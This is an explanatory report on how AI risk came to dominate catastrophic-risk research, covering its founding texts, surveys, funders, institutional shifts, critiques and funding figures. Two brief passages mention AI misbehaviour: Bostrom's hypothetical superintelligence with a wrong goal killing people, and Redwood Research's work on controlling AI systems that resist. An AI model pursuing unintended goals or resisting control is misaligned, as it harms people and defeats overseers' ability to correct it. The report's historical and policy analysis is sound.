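# The separation of AI risk from general catastrophic-risk research, and what specialisation costs

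## What is catastrophic-risk research, and where did AI begin in it?

Catastrophic-risk research is the study of events that could kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, and of how people can prevent or survive them. Its subjects include nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and artificial intelligence (AI). In the 2000s a small group of academics began to study these dangers as one field, in which AI was one of many. Since then, the field's main philanthropic funders have come to give most of their money to work on AI risk, and many of its institutions have shifted to AI as well.

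### The terms

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills a significant fraction of humanity or does comparable harm worldwide. Existential risks are the extreme end of this category. They are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of similar size, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same definitions as the common ones in the literature.

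Researchers have not agreed on how large "significant" is. In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, counted 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage as a global catastrophe on its website *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It ruled out 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars and saw no need for a precise line in between. Later writers set higher thresholds. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for two international bodies, adopt a loss of at least 10% of the world's population and mention a rival proposal of 25%. On the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 100 million people, ten times the 2008 figure but only 5.4% of humanity, so it meets the 2008 threshold but not the later ones. Sundaram and Mani find only two events in the human past that might meet the 10% threshold: the Black Death and a much-contested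 population collapse after the prehistoric eruption of Toba.

The rest of the vocabulary comes mostly from work on ordinary disasters. *Understanding disaster risk*, on the United Nations reference site PreventionWeb, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Exposure is the presence of people and property where the hazard can reach them, and vulnerability is whatever makes them easily harmed by it. A risk factor is a condition that makes catastrophes more likely or worse without itself being the catastrophe. War between great powers is the usual example.

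For a town on a river, a flood is a hazard. The houses on low ground are the town's exposure, and their mud-brick walls and the elderly residents without cars are its vulnerability. If the town has also quarrelled with its upstream neighbour, whose engineers run the dam and no longer share their gauge readings, the quarrel is a risk factor. It does no direct harm, but it makes a bad flood more likely and delays the warning. A flood that kills one resident in ten and leaves the others to rebuild is the town's equivalent of a global catastrophe. If the river changes course and nobody can ever live there again, the catastrophe is existential. The townspeople can spend their money on a higher dyke, which helps only against floods, or on a siren and a store of food, which would also help in a fire.

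### From one hazard to many

For most of the twentieth century, people who feared for human survival tended to worry about one threat at a time. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, observes that people discussed existential risk in terms of nuclear war because that was the one dominant danger. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, describes a series of scientists who warned about their own subjects. Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Rachel Carson wrote about pesticides, the Club of Rome about resource depletion, and Carl Sagan about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun and harvests fail.

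Beard and Torres date the unified field to *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He called a risk existential if a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second condition could cover a stable world tyranny or a civilisation that stopped advancing for good. Bostrom did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, because he thought humanity could recover from it.

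Bostrom then listed eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth might come to a sudden end, in rough order of probability, though he meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in the form of self-replicating microscopic machines, came first and nuclear war second. The third was that humans live in a computer simulation and someone switches it off. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth and a genetically engineered virus fifth. Asteroids and runaway global warming came last. By superintelligence Bostrom meant a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over people, and he worried that its makers would give it the wrong goal. If asked to solve a mathematical problem, for example, it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked.

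The paper also presented AI as a remedy. Bostrom argued that humanity should want superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument depends on how one hazard affects another, so nobody could make it by studying AI alone. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks, and gave a subjective estimate of at least 25% for the total chance of existential disaster.

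### The 2008 book and survey

The field's first large collective work was *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Cirkovic edited for Oxford University Press. Its 22 chapters are an introduction, eight on background matters such as insurance, psychological bias and public policy, and thirteen that each cover one danger. One of the thirteen is about AI. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had founded an institute devoted to the subject, and he treated AI as "a positive and negative factor in global risk", much as Bostrom had.

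The risk scholar Seth Baum (2009), reviewing the book, wrote that separate research communities had traditionally studied these catastrophes and that the editors were trying to bring them together. The general field was therefore new, and deliberately built on older specialisms. AI was one of the hazards whose study needed the general field's support in 2009. Baum was particularly glad to see chapters on AI and nanotechnology, which he called "exotic" and said lacked "strong institutional research support".

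At an Oxford conference held in the same month that the book appeared, the organisers used an informal questionnaire to ask participants for their best guess at the chance of each kind of disaster before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers.

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
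| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

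The median probability estimate for AI stays at 5% as the death toll rises from a billion to everyone, while the median for every other hazard falls, often steeply. This is perhaps because participants thought that a machine able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. They thought a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but that AI was a hundred times as likely as a natural pandemic to kill everyone. Among the eight hazards, AI ties for first place on extinction and for fifth on a billion deaths. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether AI deserved special attention, because one cared most about extinction and the other about very large disasters of any kind.

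The survey's numbers deserve little trust, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking them with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) added that the respondents did not necessarily represent the wider body of experts. The questionnaire also had no row for climate change, which several participants wrote in. The survey does record opinion within the young field, including on what to do. Some participants wanted to withhold funding for AI, while others wanted a crash programme to get the technology into the right hands. Other suggestions included building refuges and preparing for whole categories of disaster instead of individual types.

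### Why anyone grouped the hazards

Asteroids, viruses and computer programs have little in common as objects of study, but the argument for studying them together began with the rarity of the catastrophes they could cause. People have learned to manage fires, car crashes and ordinary epidemics by trial and error. Bostrom pointed out that nobody can learn that way from an event that leaves no survivors or has never happened. He concluded that societies would have to act on foresight, even though their institutions and instincts developed around much smaller dangers.

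Another trait these risks share is that nobody has much reason to pay to prevent them. Prevention is a public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, so a firm that sold it could not collect from most of the people it protected. Insurance does not solve the problem. Baum, summarising the chapter on insurance in the 2008 book, asked who would be left to collect the benefits. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), an early study by a grant-making organisation, argued that governments may also have too little incentive to work on improbable dangers whose harm everyone would share. Future generations have the most to gain from prevention, but they cannot pay for it or vote for it.

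The hazards also call for some of the same methods. Anyone who estimates the chance of an unprecedented event faces the same mental biases and an observation selection effect. This effect arises because only survivors can look back, so the historical record of any living species will not include its own extinction, however dangerous its past was.

The Future of Humanity Institute added two reasons for studying these hazards together. First, large asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and fine particles into the atmosphere and alter the climate, so what researchers learn about one applies to the others. Beard and Torres recount, for example, that research on nuclear winter drew part of its impetus from a 1980 study by Luis and Walter Alvarez, who proposed that dust from an asteroid had blocked the sun and killed the dinosaurs. Second, attention and money are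 scarce, and nobody can divide them sensibly without comparing the hazards.

Some of these reasons count more against specialising than others. Rarity and the missing market are features the hazards share, but they don't connect one hazard to another. An AI researcher and an asteroid researcher could learn about small probabilities from the same textbook and then work separately with little loss. Physical links between hazards and the need to compare them are stronger reasons, because they require somebody to look at two hazards at once.

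The early field did less work across hazards than its founders' arguments might suggest. According to Beard and Torres, most early scholars took each hazard separately, traced the path from trigger to disaster and looked for a way to interrupt it. Most of the 2008 book takes the same approach. A few chapters cross the boundaries between hazards, such as Robin Hanson's on how social collapse could amplify a small catastrophe and one on nuclear terrorism that covers whether terrorists could trick states into nuclear war. But even before specialisation, the general field consisted largely of specialists who wrote for the same book and met at the same conference.

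### The first institutions

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed, at Oxford in 2005. Baum and colleagues set up the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 to study the whole range of hazards. Most accounts date Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to 2012, though Sundaram and Mani, who work there, give 2011. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, followed in 2014.

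In early 2014 Open Philanthropy found only a few small groups working on global catastrophic risk in general, with a few million dollars a year among them. The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each had a budget of about 1.1 million dollars, so AI already had a strong position in the "general" field before large funding arrived. Open Philanthropy had no firm view at that point on whether a donor should back work on particular risks or work that cut across them.

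### What "splitting" can mean

People who say that AI has split off from the rest of the field may mean its money, institutions or research communities. Money splits when funders give AI its own budget or move to AI what they once gave to other hazards, which grant records can show. Institutions split when founders set up organisations for AI alone, or when general ones close or narrow their work. Mission statements, staff lists and closures are evidence of this. Research communities split when people who study different hazards stop reading one another's work and meeting. Citations are the best available evidence of that, and Jehn and colleagues treat two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap. They note that nobody knows exactly how far the communities in and around the field coincide.

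The three don't always coincide. A funder may use separate AI and pandemic budgets to pay two people who share an office, and two people with the same employer may never read each other's papers. Researchers also collaborate across institutions. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, describes a shared bibliography of research on every kind of existential risk, for which 51 volunteers screened 10,001 abstracts. The co-authors came from the Cambridge centre, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a group that works on emergency food supply, and more than a dozen other organisations. Grant records would list these organisations as separate recipients, without showing that their staff had worked on the same bibliography.

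## How did AI come to lead the field's institutions?

AI gained priority in two stages. Between about 2011 and 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, which became the field's main funder, each moved AI from one item on a long list to the top or near it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, smaller organisations that had worked on several hazards dropped most of them. The people who made the early decisions relied on arguments and expert opinion, with hardly any evidence from AI systems themselves.

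### A chapter that became a book

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's long-serving researchers, the chapter on AI outgrew the book and became a research project, then *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about AI alone. The institute's book on existential risk in general for a wide audience, Ord's *The Precipice*, came out six years later.

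In its first years the institute worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, but by 2010 its members thought that AI and global catastrophes mattered more. It held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. In 2017 it started a programme on AI governance, which became its largest team. It also had a biosafety group and people who worked on population ethics, so it was still a general institute, with AI as one of its signature subjects.

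The Future of Life Institute brought in AI researchers from outside. In January 2015 it gathered about 80 people in Puerto Rico for a long weekend, without journalists. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists sessions on jobs, law, when machines might match people, and whether an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in machine ability, was science or fiction. The organising committee included the founders of DeepMind and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. According to the institute's review of the year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, but by the end nearly everyone present had signed an open letter supporting research to make AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for such research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 won grants in the first round.

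The general field helped AI safety gain its own researchers and grants. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studied every hazard, supported the conference together with Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. The centre also welcomed the gift from Musk, who was one of its advisers (CSER, 2015).

### One funder's list of hazards

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff published their reasoning as they went, so it is unusually easy to see how they came to prioritise AI.

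By June 2014, Berger and his colleagues had looked briefly at seven hazards, from asteroids to antibiotic resistance, and had started on AI. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger explained how they were narrowing the list to problems that were important, uncrowded and tractable. They first set aside natural hazards, partly because humanity has survived them for so long. If the risk of extinction had been 10% in every 10,000 years, humanity's chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. The natural risk is therefore probably lower, although Berger conceded that observation selection effects make this reasoning suspect. They next set aside nuclear war and most climate work, because other philanthropists already funded them. That left biosecurity, research on geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the planet) and, possibly, AI.

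Berger put AI third and guessed that it would get less money than the other two. Most AI researchers seemed unworried about powerful autonomous machines, and he was inclined to defer to them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, added a note to the same post saying he found AI a good deal more promising than Berger did, because he thought the stakes justified the work even if it had a low chance of success.

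When Open Philanthropy's staff heard about the Puerto Rico conference, they paused their study of AI and sent two people. In its March 2015 plan, the organisation called the conference "a major update", largely because of the open letter. The experts Berger would have deferred to had now said publicly that there was something to study. Even so, biosecurity came first in the plan. AI shared second place with geoengineering, solar storms that might damage power grids, and work that cuts across several risks, such as food security.

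By September 2015, AI had risen to become one of the top priorities listed in GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), alongside the search for a biosecurity specialist. By then, Open Philanthropy's staff had spent a lot of time on a grant that added to Musk's funding, and Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* reports that the work persuaded them that AI could occupy somebody full time. They gave a trial to Daniel Dewey, whom the Future of Humanity Institute had hired a few years earlier to work on AI safety.

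In 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would get more senior staff time than any other cause that year. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution had. He had long thought the problem important and neglected, and his main doubt was whether anyone could do useful work on it so early. Conversations about open technical problems had since convinced him that they could. He also wrote that a catastrophic accident did not seem very likely to him overall, and that he saw "much room for debate" in ranking AI so high.

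Only two of the hazards on the list got specialists. For nearly everything except biosecurity, the March 2015 plan had proposed generalists who would look for good grants in several areas at once. Once AI had its own staff, there were people whose job was to find more AI grants.

### From FTX to the safety institutes

A second large funder, the Future Fund, appeared in February 2022. It gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and its published interests extended beyond AI and biology to include recovery from catastrophe, relations between great powers, and space governance. The fund ended after nine months, when its staff resigned on 10 November 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

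In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Todd (2024) concluded from more than 25 conversations in early 2024, mostly with senior people, that the collapse had left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplies many of the field's donors and staff. Todd guessed that over 60% of the movement's resources for catastrophic risk were going to AI or its consequences. Nuclear security, which Berger had passed over in 2014 as crowded, was getting almost nothing from the movement. One reader of Todd's post suggested that the field separate AI, biology and nuclear war, and stop using the general name for events that were mostly about one subject.

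OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. Within months, people who had never heard of existential risk were arguing about it. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

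The signatories put the old field's list of dangers to a new use, which was to show governments what sort of problem AI was and how seriously to take it. Governments already accepted pandemics and nuclear war as their responsibility. The signatories did not claim that the three dangers affect one another. They also did not name climate change, although the words "such as" allow for it.

Governments responded by creating institutions devoted only to AI. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park, and other countries followed. A year later, an international network of these institutes met in San Francisco, and the think tank IAPS asked in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* what the network should work on and whom it should admit. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in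 its institute's name. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as PubKGroup's news digest *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reported. Researchers could now work on AI risk in a government office without first working in general catastrophic-risk research.

### What became of the general organisations

| Organisation | Before | After | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
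| Future of Humanity Institute | Existential risks of all kinds, with much work on AI | Closed | April 2024 | Conflict with its university faculty |
| ERA fellowship | AI, biology, nuclear war, climate | AI; later also AI with biosecurity | 2024 | Local AI expertise and the careers of AI alumni |
| Legal Priorities Project | Law and existential risk | Institute for Law & AI | By 2024 | AI the most pressing legal challenge, with little rigorous research |
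| Simon Institute | Global catastrophic risks in multilateral bodies | AI governance | After July 2022 | AI among the most consequential technologies |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice on many problems | New work mostly on AI | 2025 | Human-level AI plausible within a decade |
| Open Philanthropy | One main donor | Coefficient Giving, same causes | 2025 | More donors |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Many hazards | Many hazards | No change | None needed |
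| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Many hazards | Many hazards | No change | None needed |

The best-known closure, that of the Future of Humanity Institute, had little to do with AI. The institute traces its end to 2020, when Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy, and recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small, already approved grant into the institute's account. A large part of Open Philanthropy's biggest grant to the institute went unspent. Oxford has not given its side. In a statement reproduced in the LessWrong post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. The closure still shifted the field's balance towards AI, because the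 institute's AI governance team had left the university in 2021 and continued as an independent centre, while the more general institute closed.

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, made the most explicit choice. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but kept publishing about many others. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would do little or no research on careers outside AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) It accepted that this would leave other areas more neglected, and suggested that somebody else start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. The one cross-risk subject it kept was how AI makes other dangers worse. A critic complained that the organisation was in effect declaring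 its analysis of the world's problems finished. Koehler, who works there, answered that people trying to do good always have to pick some intermediate goal and aim at that.

ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, began in 2021, and its name once stood for Existential Risk Alliance. It says that it switched its focus to AI in 2024 and that its earlier fellows also studied subjects such as nuclear security and extreme climate change. It now has sixteen research managers, including three for a stream on AI and biology, but none for nuclear war or climate. One of the AI governance managers used to work on nuclear safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency. ERA's staff defended the change by pointing to Cambridge's AI researchers and to how well the AI alumni had done. Two former research managers, one for AI governance and one for climate, were unconvinced. They said that the AI fellows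 had been older and more numerous, and that there were more junior jobs in AI. They also said that Cambridge's real advantage was that people working on different risks met there.

The lawyers who founded the Legal Priorities Project set out to find the most valuable subjects for legal research. They looked at problems from pandemic preparedness to the design of institutions before settling on AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. Of the organisations in the table, it comes closest to having compared the hazards before specialising. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, began in 2021 with the aim of helping international bodies deal with global catastrophes. It has since narrowed its work to AI, according to EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. Convergence Analysis, which had worked on strategy for existential risk in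 general, relaunched in March 2024 as an institute for AI scenarios and governance.

The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, broadened its focus beyond AI for a while. In October 2015, nine months after the Puerto Rico conference, it rebuilt its website to cover biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change as well as AI, and then joined a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons. It has since returned to AI, which was the lead topic in its June, July and August 2026 newsletters.

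A list of organisations that shifted towards AI doesn't show how many did not, and nobody has published a full count. The Cambridge centre and Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, both founded before the large AI grants, still study many hazards. ALLFED, which works on emergency food supply, prepares for any disaster that might ruin harvests.

### Evidence, timelines, money and donors

New evidence about AI explains the later changes far better than the early ones. ERA, Convergence Analysis and 80,000 Hours all narrowed their work after ChatGPT let the public see what AI systems could do. Open Philanthropy chose AI more than six years before ChatGPT, because of views its staff had encountered in an open letter and in talks with researchers. Those views count as evidence, and it helps that Berger had said beforehand that expert opinion would influence him. But the people who signed the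 Puerto Rico letter had endorsed research into making AI robust and beneficial, without saying that AI deserved more of a donor's attention than nuclear war.

Many of the reasons given since 2016 for prioritising AI involve timelines, the field's word for forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. Karnofsky wrote that if he saw a negligible chance of such AI within 20 years, he would still work on the problem but would rank it lower. The 2025 announcement from 80,000 Hours originally referred to AGI by 2030. In early 2026 the staff changed this to "within the next decade", because they had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but they kept the same strategy. They had also ranked AI first since 2016, when they expected AGI much later. Short timelines seem to have had more influence on how much other work they dropped than on which problem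 they ranked first.

In September 2026, the head of AI and biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving cited shorter AI timelines and an expected wave of new donations as the reasons for approving AI grants faster. The organisation wants groups to be large enough to use the new money. The post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if AI took much longer.

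It is harder to tell whether money drew organisations towards AI. The Future of Humanity Institute turned to AI in 2011, before it received large grants from donors who cared about AI. Those grants arrived only after *Superintelligence* was published. According to Sandberg's accounts, about 60% of the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016 came from an Oxford school for interdisciplinary research, 20% from a reinsurance company and 20% from private donors.

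ERA's grants support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* records £661,720 for a programme on existential risks in general, and its *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* records £809,000 for the version that covers AI alone. The second sum is only about a fifth larger, and Open Philanthropy funded both versions. The Simon Institute's case fits the opposite explanation better. Much of its early money came from the Future Fund, which no longer existed by the end of 2022, and its later support includes a grant that Open Philanthropy filed under AI risk, in *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support*. The dates are too rough to show whether the institute changed its subject before or after it needed a new donor.

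Grant records would not show subtler pressures. If most of the junior jobs are in AI, as ERA's former managers said, a fellowship that judges itself by where its alumni work will shift towards AI even if nobody offers it more money to do so.

A few donors had unusual reach. Tallinn gave heavily to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, later co-founded both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy became the most important funder of the Future of Humanity Institute and the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, according to the entry *80,000 Hours* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In their scholarly history, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff attribute AI safety's rise partly to close ties to major donors and a strong shared culture.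 The same small circle funded both warnings about advanced AI and an attempt to build it. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and that Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

Open Philanthropy's process also deliberately gives major weight to the judgement of individual leaders and programme officers, as Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*. In 2014 Berger would have ranked geoengineering above AI, but Karnofsky disagreed, and two years later the organisation was following Karnofsky's view. If Berger had been the senior of the two, the field might now have a well-funded geoengineering branch and a smaller AI one.

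But Berger now runs the organisation, and AI is the largest part of its work on catastrophic risk. He writes in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) that faster progress in AI "only heightens the stakes". He was sceptical in 2014, so his change of mind suggests that events did much to persuade people in the end. But the influence of a few people best explains why AI had money, staff and institutions ready when ChatGPT arrived, and why the other hazards on the 2014 list, apart from biosecurity, did not.

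### *Democratising Risk* and the replies

The best-known attack on this came from two researchers inside the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre, who published *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. They argued that one outlook, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", dominated the study of existential risk. They traced it to transhumanism (the hope that technology will radically improve human beings), total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare, so a vast future population counts for a great deal) and a strong form of longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter most). Very few people hold all of these beliefs, but Cremer and Kemp thought the beliefs shaped which dangers the field studied and which remedies it proposed.

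Cremer and Kemp's complaint about method bears most directly on AI. They thought the field had concentrated on hazards and largely ignored exposure and vulnerability. A researcher who asks only which single hazard could kill everyone will put AI high on the list, as the participants in the 2008 survey did, but one who asks what could make societies fragile enough to collapse may start with climate change or inequality. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the ethics of extinction from the study of how it might happen, bring in more disciplines, and give the public a say in how much risk to accept and what to do about it.

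When Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, she said senior scholars had privately told her and Kemp that criticising the movement's central figures might lead to a loss of funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She said the two of them did not know whether the fear was justified, but that a field was not free if people in it felt that fear. She proposed breaking up the big funding bodies and relying less on technology billionaires.

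Some readers replied, with good reason, that the "techno-utopian" label lumped together beliefs that researchers hold separately, and that nobody needs to be a utilitarian or a transhumanist to fear extinction. Ord had argued the year before that concern for people alive today and duties to past generations are also reasons to prevent extinction. Open Philanthropy's early posts also fit the label badly. Berger's case in 2014 rested mostly on how dangerous and how crowded each problem was, though he granted that the weight given to future generations makes a large difference. On funding, Cremer and Kemp reported a fear that funders would punish critics, but no case in which one had. Such a fear could do damage without any punishment, but the charge is very hard to test because there is no record of the papers people decided not to write.

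After FTX failed, people well inside the movement made a milder version of the argument about donors. Todd suggested that a billion dollars in a foundation independent of Open Philanthropy might be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy's funds. He wrote that every team has blind spots and that talented people dislike careers that depend on so few decision-makers. One reader objected that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy were choosing its grants very badly. Another expected a new foundation to fund much of what Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway. Donors other than Good Ventures have since become more important, and supplied roughly a fifth of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. But they give through the same organisation, so the same staff still make many of the funding decisions.

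## How is the money divided?

Among private donors who treat global catastrophes as a single field, most of the money for preventing them goes to AI. In 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving committed more than five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity, the work of preventing and containing dangerous outbreaks. AI safety accounts for a small part of the total once climate philanthropy or government spending is included.

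The figures come from funders and analysts who counted different things in different years. Coefficient Giving reported its own grants in September 2026. For nuclear risk, *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) averages seven years of private giving, and Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists what a new group of donors funded. The climate range comes from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other donors. Someone outside the Survival and Flourishing Fund counted its figures by hand.

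| Hazard | Year | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| AI | 2025 | $351 million | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| AI | 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same, projected to December | Coefficient Giving |
| Biosecurity | 2024 | $30 million | Coefficient Giving's grants | Coefficient Giving |
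| Biosecurity | 2025 | $65 million | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| Biosecurity | 2026 | Over $150 million | The same, up to September | Coefficient Giving |
| AI | 2025 | $29.4 million | Survival and Flourishing Fund, midpoint estimate | Outside hand count |
| Biosecurity | 2025 | $2.6 million | The same | Outside hand count |
| Other catastrophic risks | 2025 | $0.2 million | The same | Outside hand count |
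| Nuclear war | 2014–2020 | $47 million a year | All private philanthropy on nuclear issues | Toma |
| Nuclear war | January 2026 | $5.4 million | One round of grants from the new consortium | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| Climate change | 2023 | $9–15 billion | All philanthropy to reduce climate risk | Coefficient Giving |

### Donors who fund several hazards

Coefficient Giving's ratio of AI to biosecurity funding was 5.6 to 1 in 2024 and 5.4 to 1 in 2025. The 2026 figures aren't directly comparable, because the AI figure is what the organisation expects to commit by the end of the year, while the biosecurity figure is what it had committed by September. Dividing them gives 6.7 to 1. If biosecurity grants continued at the pace of the first eight months, they would reach about $225 million by December and the ratio would be about 4.4 to 1. Large grants arrive irregularly, so this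 is not a forecast, and the ratios for the two complete years are a better guide.

Grants for biosecurity have grown almost as fast as those for AI. They more than doubled in 2025 and had more than doubled again by September 2026. AI's growth has therefore not shrunk funding for the only other hazard for which Coefficient Giving hired specialists a decade ago. Biosecurity funding might have grown more if less money had gone to AI, but grant records can't show what a funder would have done otherwise.

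These sums are commitments, and some will take years to spend. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they resist, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. AI safety groups' annual spending has probably grown more slowly than these commitments.

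The Survival and Flourishing Fund favours AI even more heavily. Of the $34.2 million it allocated in 2025, about 86% went to AI, 7% to biology and 0.5% to other catastrophic risks. The remaining 6% or so went to other subjects, including fertility, forecasting and mathematics.

One person compiled those percentages by reading the websites of 89 organisations that the fund recommended. The compiler placed each organisation in one or two categories, then calculated a minimum and a maximum for every category. The minimum counts only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly or wholly on the subject. The maximum adds the full grant of every organisation that does some work on it. The published estimate is the midpoint. For AI the two limits are $28.2 million and $30.6 million, or 82% and 89% of the round, so disputes about borderline cases would hardly affect the result.

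The compiler appears to work for an organisation that the fund has supported or might support, so may have an interest in how the money is split. But the fund's list of grants is public, and anyone can redo the count. A bigger limitation is that the compiler classified organisations by their work in the previous two years, because several had recently moved to AI, so some of the fund's shift towards AI may have happened without any change in whom it supports. The compiler had the impression that the fund once spread its money more widely, over nuclear war, general resilience and policy, but did not analyse earlier years as thoroughly.

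The two limits for biology differ by $625,000, the total that went to organisations the compiler assigned to both biology and another subject. So at most 2% of the round went to organisations that divide their time between AI and biology, though a group the compiler classed under biology alone might still have an AI project. For catastrophic risks other than AI and biology, the minimum was $30,000, roughly the cost of a part-time researcher.

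### Nuclear war

Nuclear philanthropy has different donors, and its funding problems began separately. In June 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's largest funders, announced that it would leave after a final three-year, $30 million programme. It had been giving about $15 million a year, nearly a third of the field's $47 million total. Toma, who has worked in peace and security philanthropy for more than 15 years, expected a net loss of only about $5 million a year after 2023. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and runs funds for several hazards, planned to give about $10 million a year.

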